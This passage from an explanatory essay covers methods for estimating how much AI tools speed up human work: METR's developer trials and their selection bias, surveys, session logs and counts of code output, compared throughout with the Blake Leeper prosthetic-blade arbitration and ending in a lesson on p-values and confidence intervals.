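Some developers also failed to finish tasks after the coin toss assigned them to be done without AI, and one finished none of these. This could bias the result more than withholding tasks beforehand. When a developer withholds a task before the coin toss, the remaining tasks are still divided fairly between the two conditions. But if developers abandon the hardest tasks only when they can't use AI, the tasks they complete without AI will be easier than those they complete with it, making AI look less useful than it is.

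Finally, developers who ran AI agents found it hard to say how long a task had taken. A developer might spend 10 minutes instructing an agent, work on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and then spend 10 minutes checking the result. The task took an hour by the clock but 20 minutes of the developer's attention. METR considered this a smaller problem overall, but thought the recorded times were unreliable for people who ran several agents at once.

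### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has 100 tasks, each of which would take two hours without AI. AI helps a little with 60 of them and a lot with the other 40.

| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ordinary tasks | 120 | 102 | 15% |
| 40 tasks well suited to AI | 80 | 18 | 77.5% |
| All 100 | 200 | 120 | 40% |

Because every task would take the same time without AI, the average saving is

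(60 × 15% + 40 × 77.5%) ÷ 100 = 40%

The developer is unwilling to do the 40 suitable tasks without AI and submits only the other 60. The researcher tosses a fair coin for each submitted task, everyone follows the rules, and the researcher measures a time saving of about 15%. That is correct for the 60 tasks but badly understates the effect on the developer's work as a whole, where AI makes them 1.67 times as fast, rather than the 1.18 times that a 15% saving implies. Recruiting more developers who withhold tasks in the same way would make the researcher more confident in the 15% estimate without correcting the error.

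The size of the error is

share of tasks withheld × (saving on withheld tasks − saving on submitted tasks)

or 0.4 × (77.5 − 15) = 25 percentage points. A researcher can ask participants how many tasks they withheld, but the saving on those tasks is exactly what the trial didn't measure.

METR argued that its estimate was probably a lower bound, because the missing developers and tasks were the ones with the highest expected gains. But developers in the first trial expected AI to speed them up, and it slowed them down. If developers withhold tasks on which AI only feels helpful, the estimate could be accurate or even overstate the time saved.

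TFD (2026) analysed METR's public data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. Across all developers, AI reduced task time by 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour and 5% on the rest, so their predictions seem to contain some information. The evidence is thin, though, because TFD gives no margin of error and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference.

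TFD also made a rough correction for selection, which gave a saving of about 20%. It assumed that half the data were missing and that the missing half resembled the highest gains in the data METR had. The true saving could be higher, since people who refuse to give up AI for even half their tasks may gain more than anyone who took part. METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, because a developer who might misjudge a saving of 20 minutes is less likely to confuse two hours with 20 hours. These data don't show how large the bias is.

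### Paying people to stop

The most direct remedy is to pay participants more. METR suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse to take part and those who join follow the rules.

Paying people to work without AI may be expensive. In a later survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month (METR, 2026). If that means a month's salary, someone earning $10,000 a month would want about $2,900 to go without. Paying 57 such people would cost about $165,000, which an AI company could afford but many academics could not. METR considers the evidence weak because nobody had to pay, an AI model estimated the salaries, and some answers exceeded the respondent's whole salary.

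METR suggested taking away some respondents' AI for a month so that the question about price would not be hypothetical. This could also help with selection. If researchers recorded how much money each person demanded, then chose at random who had to stop, they could check whether people who demanded more also lost more. A strong relationship would give them some basis for guessing how much people who refused at any price would lose.

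Higher pay doesn't restore developers' habit of coding without AI, though. If they are out of practice, the trial will partly measure how much they now depend on AI. That is more useful for predicting the effect of an outage than for estimating how much AI has added to their performance.

Researchers can set the tasks themselves so that participants can't withhold any. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to build a simple web server as quickly as possible, some of them with GitHub Copilot, and found a 56% speed-up. Becker and colleagues objected that the task was unlike most development work and probably resembled many examples in the model's training data. Setting the tasks also doesn't help researchers recruit people who refuse to join.

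Researchers could instead assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but those facing weeks without AI would have more reason to decline the whole trial. Researchers also couldn't compare the same developer's work with and without AI, so they would need more participants.

### Comparing one model with another

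Most people who refuse to work without AI will accept an older model for a day, as in METR's comparison of Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.6. Comparing a new model with an older one is probably the best design for a company deciding whether to upgrade, because its staff would use AI either way.

It is tempting to chain such results together to recover the total gain. If a first model made people 1.3 times as fast as no AI, and a second made them 1.8 times as fast as the first, the total would be

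1.3 × 1.8 = 2.34

This is valid only if both figures apply to the same kind of people doing the same tasks. The first link is the hardest to measure because only it requires people to work without AI. An old trial can provide that figure for an old model, but as developers attempt more ambitious tasks, the figure becomes less relevant to their current work.

### Following people as they adopt the tool

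When a company introduces a tool in stages, the staff who don't have it yet are a fair control group only if the company chose the order at random. Usually, companies let people adopt the tool when they like.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, used records of staff who adopted in this way. They followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools. For engineers, according to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), they compared 192 people who adopted AI agents with 74 who did not. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. Their method removes fixed differences between people, and changes that affect everyone in the same month. In its simplest form the calculation is

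effect = (adopters' output after − before) − (non-adopters' output after − before)

If adopters went from 100 lines of code a day to 250 while non-adopters went from 100 to 130, the estimated effect would be 120 lines a day.

The engineers who adopted agents wrote much more code afterwards, but they had chosen when to start, a limitation that Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge. An engineer might adopt an agent in the month a big coding project begins. Subtracting that engineer's usual output doesn't solve this, because the project would have raised output even without the agent. The non-adopters are also a poor substitute for people without AI, because they could still have used a chatbot every day or an agent four times a month.

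This method works best before everyone has adopted AI. Firms that want a clean comparison have to choose at random, before the launch, who gets AI first and who waits, because they can't recreate the waiting group later.

### Asking people

Surveys avoid the refusal problem because answering a question about working without AI is much easier than doing it. But the answers depend heavily on the question. In METR's survey, the median respondent thought AI had tripled their speed but had increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording.

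Both answers could be honest. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand, a tenfold speedup. But if the dashboard is worth no more than half an hour of their usual work, they should have skipped it. METR calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks", and people do more of them when AI makes them faster.

The survey also gave some reason to doubt respondents' recall. They estimated that in March 2025 AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable, but METR's trial was measuring a slowdown around that time. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because the trial involved different people and measured speed rather than value. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more. It could see the public work of two of them, and judged that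 both had overstated the gain.

Surveys also have a selection problem. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR recommends surveying managers as well, since they decide whether spending on AI is worthwhile. Even if a company doesn't believe the size of the reported gains, it could still learn whether they are rising by repeating the same carefully worded survey every few months.

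### Reading activity logs

AI coding tools keep transcripts of each session, so researchers can study work that people have already done. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January with Claude Code. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work by hand. METR divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, counting each ten-minute window in which they typed something. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across individuals.

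METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain. On a test sample of 34 estimates, the model's answers were typically within a factor of two or three of a human's, and usually too high. Transcripts also omit work done without AI. Someone who works four times as fast with AI for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day, an overall gain of 2.5 times.

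A harder problem is that people would not have done some of this work by hand. METR's staff examined eight pieces of code and judged that about three and a half of them would not have existed without AI. The research group Epoch AI gives the same warning about its estimates for engineers working on OpenAI's Codex, who would have built less or built something different without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an extreme case. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were valuable, but Anthropic did not save four years of labour, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

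METR's trials might have been too pessimistic because they measured one task at a time. In the logs, the employee with the highest ratio kept more than two main agents running at once on average. METR proposes that future trials let people work on several tasks at once, which would include the benefit of running agents in parallel.

None of these substitutes reproduces the 2025 trial's comparison of work with and without AI. For most employers, randomising between models is enough, because they are no longer considering working without AI. Anyone who needs to know the total gain from AI, such as a government trying to judge how fast AI is accelerating AI research, still needs some people to work without it. A small, well-paid group working on assigned tasks would be more useful than a large group that chooses which tasks to submit.

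### Why counting output is not enough

Companies already have figures that need no control group, such as the amount of code their engineers produce. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, though people sometimes quote it as though AI had made engineers eight times as productive.

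In the first METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines of code per predicted hour of work but took 19% longer to finish their tasks. They therefore wrote roughly 24% more code per hour actually worked (1.47 / 1.19). A manager who measured productivity by lines of code per hour would have seen a gain, even though the tasks took longer.

One reason is longer code for the same function. Another is that AI makes it easy to write code nobody badly needs. Extra code can also create work for others, and Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. Finally, uplift compares work with and without AI in the same period, while a comparison between 2024 and 2026 includes everything else that changed at a fast-growing company, including who works there and what they are building.

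Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view with which some colleagues disagree, tried to work out what an eightfold increase in code would imply. The simplest version of the model assumes that AI speeds up only coding, and that research depends on both code and other work such as planning experiments. If code output rises M times, and coding used to take up a share β of working time, then

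researcher's total output rises by a factor of M^β

With β at one half, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the output. Kwa also considers how much of the increase might be padding. In the first METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for tasks where they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a rough middle value of 1.83 gives about 4.4. The table applies the formula to both figures.

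| Share of time once spent coding | Code up 8 times | Code up 4.4 times |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 2.8 |

The same count of code is therefore compatible with a gain of 1.6 times or 4.3 times, before allowing for code of little use. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, which assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly between coding and other work. That assumption is doubtful if, as Kwa suggests, writing code has become more fun. The estimate also excludes any help AI gives with the non-coding half of the job, and including that help would raise it.

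Anthropic's research as a whole also depends on computing power, so even a correct figure for its researchers would not measure the overall speed-up. This may be why Anthropic said in April that AI was well short of doubling its overall pace of progress, while its research staff, polled in March, gave a median estimate of a fourfold increase in their own output. Anthropic could narrow the range of estimates by publishing how its researchers divide their time and how much longer its code has become for the same functionality.

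## Estimating a baseline that nobody can observe

Blake Leeper was born without most of his calf muscles, shin bones and feet, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport panel had to compare his running with how he would have run on intact legs. Each side modelled that hypothetical performance. One model implied that his blades slowed him by almost two seconds over 400 metres, and the other that they made him about seven seconds faster. Anyone who estimates how long a piece of work would have taken without AI faces a similar problem, usually with less data.

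### Two models of one runner

Alena Grabowski's team at the University of Colorado tested Leeper in August 2018, looking separately at each part of a race. For the start, they measured his speed over the first 20 metres and fitted a curve to it. In the version that Beck and colleagues later published, the speed after t seconds is

speed(t) = top speed × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where τ is larger for a runner who accelerates slowly. The model predicted that Leeper would run 100 metres in 12.45 seconds. The team then kept his top speed but gave him the acceleration of able-bodied sprinters from an Italian study, and the prediction fell to 11.04. The difference, 1.41 seconds, was their estimate of what the blades cost him at the start.

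They estimated that he lost 0.40 seconds on the bend, because he slowed by 6% on the inside lane of an outdoor track, whereas able-bodied runners should slow by about 3%. They found no advantage in his top speed, endurance or use of oxygen. Adding the two losses, they concluded that he could in theory run 1.81 seconds faster on intact legs, provided that the parts of the race did not affect one another. They gave no margin of error.

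Peter Weyand and Matthew Bundle, for the IAAF, began with the length of the blades. Leeper's legs measured 107 cm on his blades, and they calculated that 92 cm would suit the rest of his body. While a runner's foot is on the ground, the body travels forward by roughly the length of the leg, and

speed = contact length ÷ contact time

If contact time stays the same, legs that are 14% shorter reduce top speed by 14%, from 11.4 to 9.8 metres per second. Weyand and Bundle then used the endurance formula from the Pistorius research to convert top speed into a race time. Beck and colleagues report an aerobic speed of 4.3 metres per second for Leeper. With that value, the formula gives 49.9 seconds for the longer legs and 58.1 for the shorter ones, a difference of about eight seconds.

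| Part of the estimate | Grabowski's team | The IAAF's experts | The panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 s lost | 0.5 to 0.6 s lost | 0.5 to 1.41 s lost |
| Bend | 0.40 s lost | No loss | Up to 0.40 s lost |
| Length of the blades | No effect | About 8 s gained | Outweighs the losses |
| Whole race | 1.81 s lost | 7 s or more gained | Several seconds gained |

Most of the disagreement comes from the third row, where Grabowski's team entered zero. They relied on their own study of five runners, which the panel did not find persuasive.

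### Testing the models on races he had run

Researchers can test a model of an unobservable performance by having it predict an observable one. Leeper's best 100-metre time was 10.91 seconds, so the Colorado prediction of 12.45 was 1.54 seconds too slow. That error is larger than the 1.41-second effect the team was trying to measure.

The team replied that everyone runs faster in competition than a laboratory model predicts, and that they had used the same method for both kinds of runner. The errors would cancel out only if they were the same size, but the prediction for the able-bodied sprinters was too slow by 0.75 seconds, about half the error for Leeper. If we correct each prediction by the error for that kind of runner, the loss at the start falls from 1.41 seconds to about 0.6, close to Weyand's estimate.

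The IAAF's model also does badly on this test, predicting 49.9 seconds for a race that Leeper had run in 44.38, even though the formula assumes a running start. He stopped the aerobic test early, so the estimate of his aerobic speed may be too low, which may explain part of the error. This error matters less, because scaling both predictions down to fit his real time still leaves a difference of over seven seconds between them.

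The assumption about contact time is more doubtful. Grabowski's team called the eight-second figure "an overly simplistic guess" and argued that runners on shorter blades compensate in other ways, such as taking quicker steps. If quicker steps recovered half of the lost speed, the difference would fall to about four seconds. The eight-second figure is also an estimate for Leeper on shorter blades, not on intact legs. With intact legs, he would regain whatever time he loses on blades at the start and on the bend, which reduces the net advantage to between 6.2 and 7.5 seconds.

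Other runners' times provided some evidence. In 2018 the Paralympic authorities tightened their limit on blade length, and three of the eight finalists from one 400-metre event at the 2016 Paralympics then had to switch to shorter blades. Their best times afterwards were up to six seconds slower. But the change did not affect every athlete's times, and the IAAF's own experts accepted that something else might have slowed these three.

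### Is the implied runner believable?

The panel made a simpler check. If the blades cost Leeper 1.81 seconds, his best time on intact legs would be

44.38 − 1.81 = 42.57 seconds

which is almost half a second inside the world record. Subtracting 1.41 seconds from his 100-metre time gives 9.50, which would also be a world record. The panel did not think it more likely than not that Leeper would have been the fastest sprinter in history, and concluded that something must offset or at least reduce the losses.

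Experts from the University of Queensland, also appearing for the IAAF, applied the 1.81 seconds to the ten fastest double amputees. Three of them would have reached the 2016 Olympic final, with Leeper winning and Pistorius third. One prodigy among them would be unremarkable, but this many would be very surprising, since fewer than one person in 2,000 is a double below-knee amputee. The experts also counted ten double below-knee amputees who had run 400 metres in under 51 seconds, but only three single ones, although single amputations are far more common. (Elsewhere the award gives the number of double amputees as 29, and the panel, apparently by mistake, credits all 29 with times under 50 seconds.)

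This check shows that 1.81 seconds is probably too large a net loss, but not that the blades help. A net loss of half a second would imply a time of 43.88 seconds, which is excellent but not a record. The panel needed the evidence about leg length to conclude that he has an advantage, and not just that the loss is overstated.

By the same check, the IAAF's estimate implies that Leeper would have run between about 50.6 and 51.9 seconds on intact legs. More than 9,000 men ran 51 seconds or faster in 2019. A full-time athlete with years of good coaching might have been no faster than that, but the estimate seems a little too slow. The panel accepted Weyand's conclusion only as far as an advantage of "several seconds".

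The times for each quarter of the race provide another check. The table compares Leeper's times in Prague with the average for seven finalists at the 2017 World Championships.

| | First 100 m | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeper | 11.92 | 10.32 | 10.84 | 11.32 | 44.42 |
| Seven finalists | 11.01 | 10.07 | 11.02 | 12.57 | 44.67 |

Leeper lost 0.91 seconds in the first quarter and gained 1.25 in the last. The Colorado team's list of components doesn't explain that gain, because the team had found his endurance to be normal. Beck and colleagues later suggested that differences in pacing or conditions could explain it, but acknowledged that blades might help a runner hold a high speed for longer. A list of components is probably incomplete if it can't account for a large part of the observed result.

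The panel could decide without an exact answer. On the evidence it accepted, the blades could have slowed Leeper by at most 1.81 seconds, so he had a net advantage if their extra length saved him more than that. The eight-second estimate could be four times too large and the conclusion would still hold. It is often more useful to work out how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision than to try to make the estimate precise.

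### Inferring a leg from the rest of the body

The IAAF's argument also required an estimate of how tall Leeper would have been. The panel took it from the Paralympic rule on maximum allowable standing height (MASH), which uses the parts of the body an athlete has to predict the length of the parts that are missing. Researchers measured people with intact legs, found the combination of measurements that best predicted their height, and turned it into a formula. The version for men multiplies four measurements by fixed weights, subtracts a constant and adds an allowance of 1.91 cm for normal variation. For Leeper it gives

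(0.998 × sitting height) + (0.855 × thigh) + (0.882 × upper arm) + (0.820 × forearm) − 5.272 + 1.91

= (0.998 × 91.4) + (0.855 × 44.5) + (0.882 × 29.0) + (0.820 × 28.0) − 5.272 + 1.91

= 174.4 cm

He raced at 189.2 cm, almost 15 cm taller.

Leeper had chosen that height in 2011, when, by his account, it was the most the rule allowed him. A 2016 study found that the old formula overestimated height by 7 cm on average, and the Paralympic authorities replaced it in 2018. Leeper's limit then fell by about twice that average. The new formula has an average error of only 0.2 cm, but that doesn't guarantee a good prediction for any one person.

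Weyand and colleagues later defended MASH and reported an error of 1.91 cm for an individual. If that is one standard deviation, about one able-bodied man in six is taller than his MASH. The panel was therefore too confident when it wrote that no able-bodied athlete would be significantly taller than the formula allowed. But Leeper stood more than eight standard deviations above his predicted height, which ordinary variation cannot explain.

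Grabowski's team had two more practical objections. MASH estimates barefoot height, although able-bodied runners may wear soles up to 4 cm thick. It also limits standing height, although blades compress under a runner's weight. *Equivalent running leg lengths require prosthetic legs to be longer* (2023) supports the second point. Among athletes with one blade, the prosthetic leg was 2.4 cm longer than the other when they stood still but about 2 cm shorter at two of the three points measured in the stride. A blade may therefore need to be about 4 cm longer than a biological leg when standing to match its length in a race. Allowing 4 cm for each objection would still leave Leeper almost 7 cm too tall.

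### Whose bodies the formula describes

The formula was based on white people, and Leeper is Black. After the ruling in October 2020, his lawyers called the rule racist, arguing that its reference population did not represent athletes like him. If Black athletes tend to have longer lower legs for a given sitting height, the formula will underestimate how tall Black amputees would have been.

World Athletics (2020) replied that it knew of no proof that African-American athletes had significantly different proportions, and certainly none that could explain a 15 cm gap. The lack of proof is a weak argument if few people have looked for it. The size of the gap is a much stronger argument, because the formula could be somewhat wrong for Black athletes without being wrong by 15 cm.

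Leeper then applied to race on shorter blades, at a height of 185.42 cm. Weyand and Bundle, who had testified against him, tested him on these blades early in 2021 and measured his standing height at 184 cm. A review panel set up by World Athletics (2021) rejected his application in April. It concluded that MASH applied to Black athletes, that he was still running unnaturally tall, and that the extra height made him faster.

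He appealed, and a different panel ruled against him in June. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (2021), researchers had checked the formula on small groups in Japan and Australia, on the premise that bodily proportions vary mainly with geographic distance and not with race. Leeper's side offered no evidence against that premise. The limited evidence about Black athletes of African descent gave some support to the formula and none to the objection, so the panel refused to treat MASH as unsound merely because no one had tested it on Black athletes. But all the experts agreed that such a test would be desirable, and the panel strongly encouraged World Athletics to run one.

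*Race and geography impact validity of maximum allowable standing height equations* (Baum and Man, 2024) tested the formulas on body measurements of 3,026 Black and white Americans from a US Army survey. Of the 12 equations, six for each sex, only two gave valid heights for Black Americans and three for white Americans. Leeper's side was therefore right that the formulas needed more testing. But race seems to have been only part of the problem, since the formulas came from white Spaniards and did almost as badly for white Americans.

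A count of failed equations doesn't show how large the errors were. An equation can fail such a test by only a centimetre or two, but Leeper needed an error of about 10 cm for even his shorter blades to be allowed. No plausible correction seems large enough to change the first ruling. The second ruling is less certain, because allowances of 4 cm for shoes and 4 cm for compression would cover most of the 9.6 cm excess that World Athletics measured. However, the two allowances may overlap, and the study of compression appeared two years after the ruling.

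### The argument moves to the journals

Largely the same people continued the dispute in print. In a January 2022 paper, Beck and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knows exactly how fast a runner on blades would be with biological legs, and that no published model accurately predicts 400-metre times. CU Boulder's press release, *World's fastest blade runner gets no competitive advantage from prostheses, study shows*, was less careful. In it, Grabowski says blades give no competitive advantage over 400 metres, whereas the paper's weaker conclusion is compatible with a probable advantage.

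Weyand and colleagues rejected the paper's standard of comparison, and complained in August that it had not addressed the disproportionate length of Leeper's legs. The paper did report that length, which the team's original submission to the IAAF had omitted.

In 2023 Connick and colleagues, the Queensland experts, criticised the estimate for the start of the race. The model followed able-bodied sprinters until they reached 98% of top speed but stopped at about 80% for Leeper, so it covered less of his acceleration than theirs. They also objected to calling the data experimental, since the study had no control. This objection is fair, but it applies to every estimate in this case, including the IAAF's. Grabowski's team had complained to the panel that a proper control would mean testing a runner before and after amputation, alongside an identical twin.

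### A procedure for other missing baselines

The blade case suggests a way to estimate any baseline that nobody can observe. The first step is to list every way the aid helps or hinders, estimate the size of each effect, and add them up with their uncertainties. The second is to work out what unaided performance the total implies and judge whether it is believable.

The first step is the easiest to get wrong. The Colorado team added up only losses, whereas people estimating AI's benefits are more likely to list only gains. An invented example shows the difference this makes. A programmer works 40 hours with AI and estimates how long the same output would have taken without it.

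| Activity | Hours with AI | Estimated hours without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 12 | 36 ± 12 |
| Looking things up | 4 | 8 ± 3 |
| Checking and correcting code | 10 | 4 ± 2 |
| Meetings and planning | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 40 | 62 |

AI makes this person three times as fast at writing code, but only 1.55 times as fast over the week. Someone who forgot that AI had added six hours of checking would estimate 1.7 times.

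If the three errors are independent, the margin on the total is √(12² + 3² + 2²), or about 12.5 hours, and the speed-up is roughly 1.2 to 1.9. But one person made all three guesses, and someone too optimistic about one is probably too optimistic about the others. In that case the margins add up to 17 hours, and the range widens to 1.1 to 2.0. The total also implies that the programmer used to produce about 65% as much in a 40-hour week, a figure their employer can compare with old records.

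### Asking experts how long it would have taken

Experts can estimate unaided performance quickly, but they may be badly wrong. In the Active Site laboratory trial, planners expected almost three times as many people to succeed without AI as actually did. Without a control group, they might have compared the AI group's result with that estimate and concluded that AI made novices perform far worse.

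Asking more experts reduces random errors but not a bias they share. Researchers can measure that bias by including some tasks whose times without AI are already known, and not telling the experts which ones they are. If the experts' estimates for these tasks are typically twice the true times, the researchers have reason to halve the other estimates. The Colorado model failed the same test when it predicted Leeper's 100-metre time. The test works only if the known tasks resemble the unknown ones, and the tasks people now give to AI are often bigger than anything they used to do by hand.

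It also helps to choose experts who have no stake in the answer. Leeper's lawyers wrote that Grabowski's team had been "enlisted to make his case", and the IAAF quoted this against them. Engineers at a software company are in a similar position when asked how much time the company's own product saves.

### Borrowing an old control group

Researchers can also compare people who have AI today with a control group from an earlier study. Grabowski's team in Colorado did this when it compared Leeper with the Italian sprinters. The Italian data came from a study published 14 years earlier, which measured medium-level sprinters over 30 metres on an outdoor track. Grabowski's team measured Leeper over 20 metres indoors. The team argued that these differences didn't matter, and some probably didn't, but testing a control group alongside Leeper would have avoided the argument.

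Active Site's control group is an obvious candidate for reuse, but only five of its 76 people succeeded, so the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is wide, from about 3% to 14%. If a later study gave a new model to similar novices and 20% of them finished, their success rate would be about three times the control group's. But the uncertainty in the control group alone means the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 7.

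The later study would also need the same tasks, training, time limit and kind of recruit, and even then some differences would remain. A sensible compromise is to run a small new control group alongside the AI group. If the new control group's results resemble the old one's, the researchers can cautiously combine the two control groups. If they don't, the old group is a poor baseline. The researchers should choose the old study before they see the new results, because otherwise they could pick whichever control group makes the uplift look best.

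### Human times for agent tasks

Developers who test AI agents often describe a task by how long it takes a skilled person. As a baseline for uplift, that figure depends on which people they timed and how they counted failed attempts. Suppose ten experts attempt a task. Six finish in an average of five hours, and the other four give up after ten. If the developer averages only the successes, this is a five-hour task. Including the four who gave up raises the average to seven hours, which is still too low because those four hadn't finished.

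Familiarity can matter just as much. A contractor seeing a codebase for the first time may need an eight-hour day for a repair that its maintainer could make in an hour. An agent that does it in half an hour is 16 times as fast as the contractor but only twice as fast as the maintainer. An employer should use the time of whoever would otherwise have done the work.

### AI working alone

An agent's results without human help are evidence about what people can achieve with AI, which is the other half of the comparison. In principle, a user could succeed at least as often as the agent does alone, because the user can submit whatever the agent produces.

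The Scale AI and SecureBio study showed that people using AI can score either below or above the best model working alone, so the model's score is neither a safe minimum nor a maximum for theirs. It is most informative for work done entirely on a computer, because the user still has to carry out any physical experiment the model plans.

A high score for the agent also doesn't measure uplift by itself, because people might have managed the task without AI. RAND's hacking trial and its follow-up are unusually useful because they tested people without AI and an agent on the same challenges. The agent solved them, including those in the harder attacks, which almost nobody had finished without AI. Together, the results suggest a large uplift for anyone who can use such an agent, at least on those practice networks, though no trial has measured it directly.

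### Checking a claim of tenfold speed

The panel's check on Leeper's implied time is easy to apply to claims about productivity. Suppose a programmer says that AI makes them ten times as fast. If that is true of a whole 40-hour week, the same work would have taken

40 × 10 = 400 hours

without AI, or ten working weeks. In a year, the programmer would produce what used to take a decade.

Their earlier output shows whether this is believable. If they used to finish two features a week, they should now be finishing 20 of similar size and quality. If they finish six, the gain is threefold, and the week's work would have taken about 120 hours by hand. The programmer may still be right about some of the work. If AI makes them ten times as fast for nine hours of the week and makes no difference to the other 31, the total is

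(9 × 10) + 31 = 121 hours

which fits the records. The 400 hours could also include things they would never have built by hand, which a count of features may leave out.

A programmer's earlier output is an imperfect baseline, as historical controls usually are, because the programmer has more experience now and the project may have become easier or harder. These changes could easily explain the difference between a claimed gain of 1.5 times and a recorded gain of 1.3 times, but they are unlikely to explain the difference between a claimed gain of 10 times and a recorded gain of 3 times.

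## Reading an inconclusive result

Alena Grabowski's team estimated the effect of blade length on Blake Leeper's speed as zero, because an experiment on five runners had found no statistically significant effect of height. If the panel had accepted that estimate, the IAAF would have lost its main argument. Similarly, when an AI trial finds no significant uplift, the result might be evidence that the AI system makes little difference, or the trial might have been too small to tell.

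### Five runners on longer and shorter blades

In *Prosthetic shape, but not stiffness or height, affects the maximum speed*, Taboga, Beck and Grabowski (2020) tested five male double amputees on a treadmill, using 15 combinations of blade model, stiffness and height. They raised the belt speed in steps until each man could no longer keep up for ten strides. To test height, they usually set the blades at the Paralympic height limit of the time and 2 cm above and below it. They reported that height had no effect, with a p-value of 0.762. CU Boulder (2020) quoted Grabowski as concluding that height "makes no difference when it comes to maximum speed".

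The Court of Arbitration for Sport panel gave six reasons for not relying on this study. Five athletes were too few. The p-value showed a lack of evidence for an effect, which does not establish that there was none. The men had done many maximal sprints in 10 or 11 days, perhaps without enough rest. The researchers had changed the model and stiffness as well as the height, and runners need time to get used to each change. Some of the results pointed the other way. Several journals had declined the paper, and a group of scientists had asked the one that published it to retract it.

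These reasons vary in strength. For the fifth, the panel noted that four of the five men ran fastest at one of the two greater heights when using their usual model and stiffness. But with three heights tested, at least four of five would do so by chance about 46% of the time. The rejections by other journals are also weak evidence, since journals turn down good papers too. The first two reasons alone are enough to rule out treating the study as proof of no effect.

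The study's figures also fit poorly with its conclusion. All five men could use the same blade model, the Cheetah Xtend, at all three heights.

| Height of the blades | Average top speed |
|---|---|
| 2 cm below the limit | 9.15 m/s |
| At the limit | 9.42 m/s |
| 2 cm above the limit | 9.69 m/s |

Speed rose by an average of 5.9% with 4 cm of extra leg length. Taboga and colleagues had calculated that this much extra length might add about 4% if the timing of each step stayed the same, so the increase was larger than the theory they were testing predicted. With so few runners, the result could still be due to chance.

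A few unusual trials may have hidden this trend in the overall analysis. One man's legs were too long for another blade model, so he had to run on it at 10, 12 and 14 cm above the limit, and his top speed fell from 9.67 to 8.00 metres per second. These were the only trials on blades nearly as far over the limit as Leeper's, and they are weak evidence against the IAAF's position. But they came from one man on a model he didn't normally race on.

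The panel based its conclusion that height matters on the physics of contact length and a remark by Sean Tweedy, one of the IAAF's experts, not on the study's weakness. If height had no effect, Leeper would run the same time on the shortest blades that worked as on the tallest he could still run on.

More than two years after the award, the journal PLOS ONE retracted the paper. According to its notice, *Retraction* (2022), a statistical reviewer found that the paper wrongly treated non-significance as the absence of an effect. All three authors disagreed with the retraction.

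### What a p-value measures

A p-value is the probability, if there is no effect, of getting data that point to one at least as strongly as the observed data do. A value of 0.76 means that, if height made no difference, about three quarters of such experiments would show a pattern at least as strong as this one. It does not mean there is a 76% chance that height makes no difference. We would expect a large p-value if there were no effect, but we would also often get one from a small experiment when the effect is real.

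Suppose five runners each try a short blade and a long one, and we record only which is faster. If blade height makes no difference, all five will be faster on the same blade, short or long, one time in 16, or 6.25%. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so even a unanimous result would not be significant. This design therefore has no statistical power, meaning no chance of detecting an effect, however large. Measuring speeds, as Taboga's team did, gives more power, but we can't tell how much from the p-value.

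A confidence interval shows which effect sizes fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. A narrow interval around zero is good evidence that any effect is small. A wide interval that includes zero is compatible with both no effect and a large effect.

### What the Active Site result excludes

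In Active Site's laboratory trial, four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the core work. Hong and colleagues used Fisher's exact test on this main result and got a p-value of 0.759, which is coincidentally almost the same as in the blade study. If AI made no difference, the same nine people would have finished whichever group they were in, and random assignment would have put at least four of them in the AI group about 76% of the time.

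We can calculate an approximate 95% interval for the difference in completion rates:

difference = 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points

standard error = √(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) = 3.8 points

95% interval = −1.4 ± (1.96 × 3.8) = about −9 to +6 points

This excludes the rise of almost 22 points that the trial's planners expected, and the 15-point rise, from 12% to 27%, that a panel of subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted. It does not exclude a five-point rise, which would mean 50 more successes if 1,000 people made a serious attempt at something similar.

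The lower end of the interval, a fall of nine points, is possible only if the control group's true rate is higher than the 6.6% observed. The formula assumes that the estimates follow a bell curve, which is doubtful with only four or five successes in a group. A method that the statistician Robert Newcombe designed for small counts gives an interval of about −10 to +7 points. The conclusion barely changes here, but with even fewer successes the simple formula can be badly wrong, so exact methods like Fisher's are a better choice.

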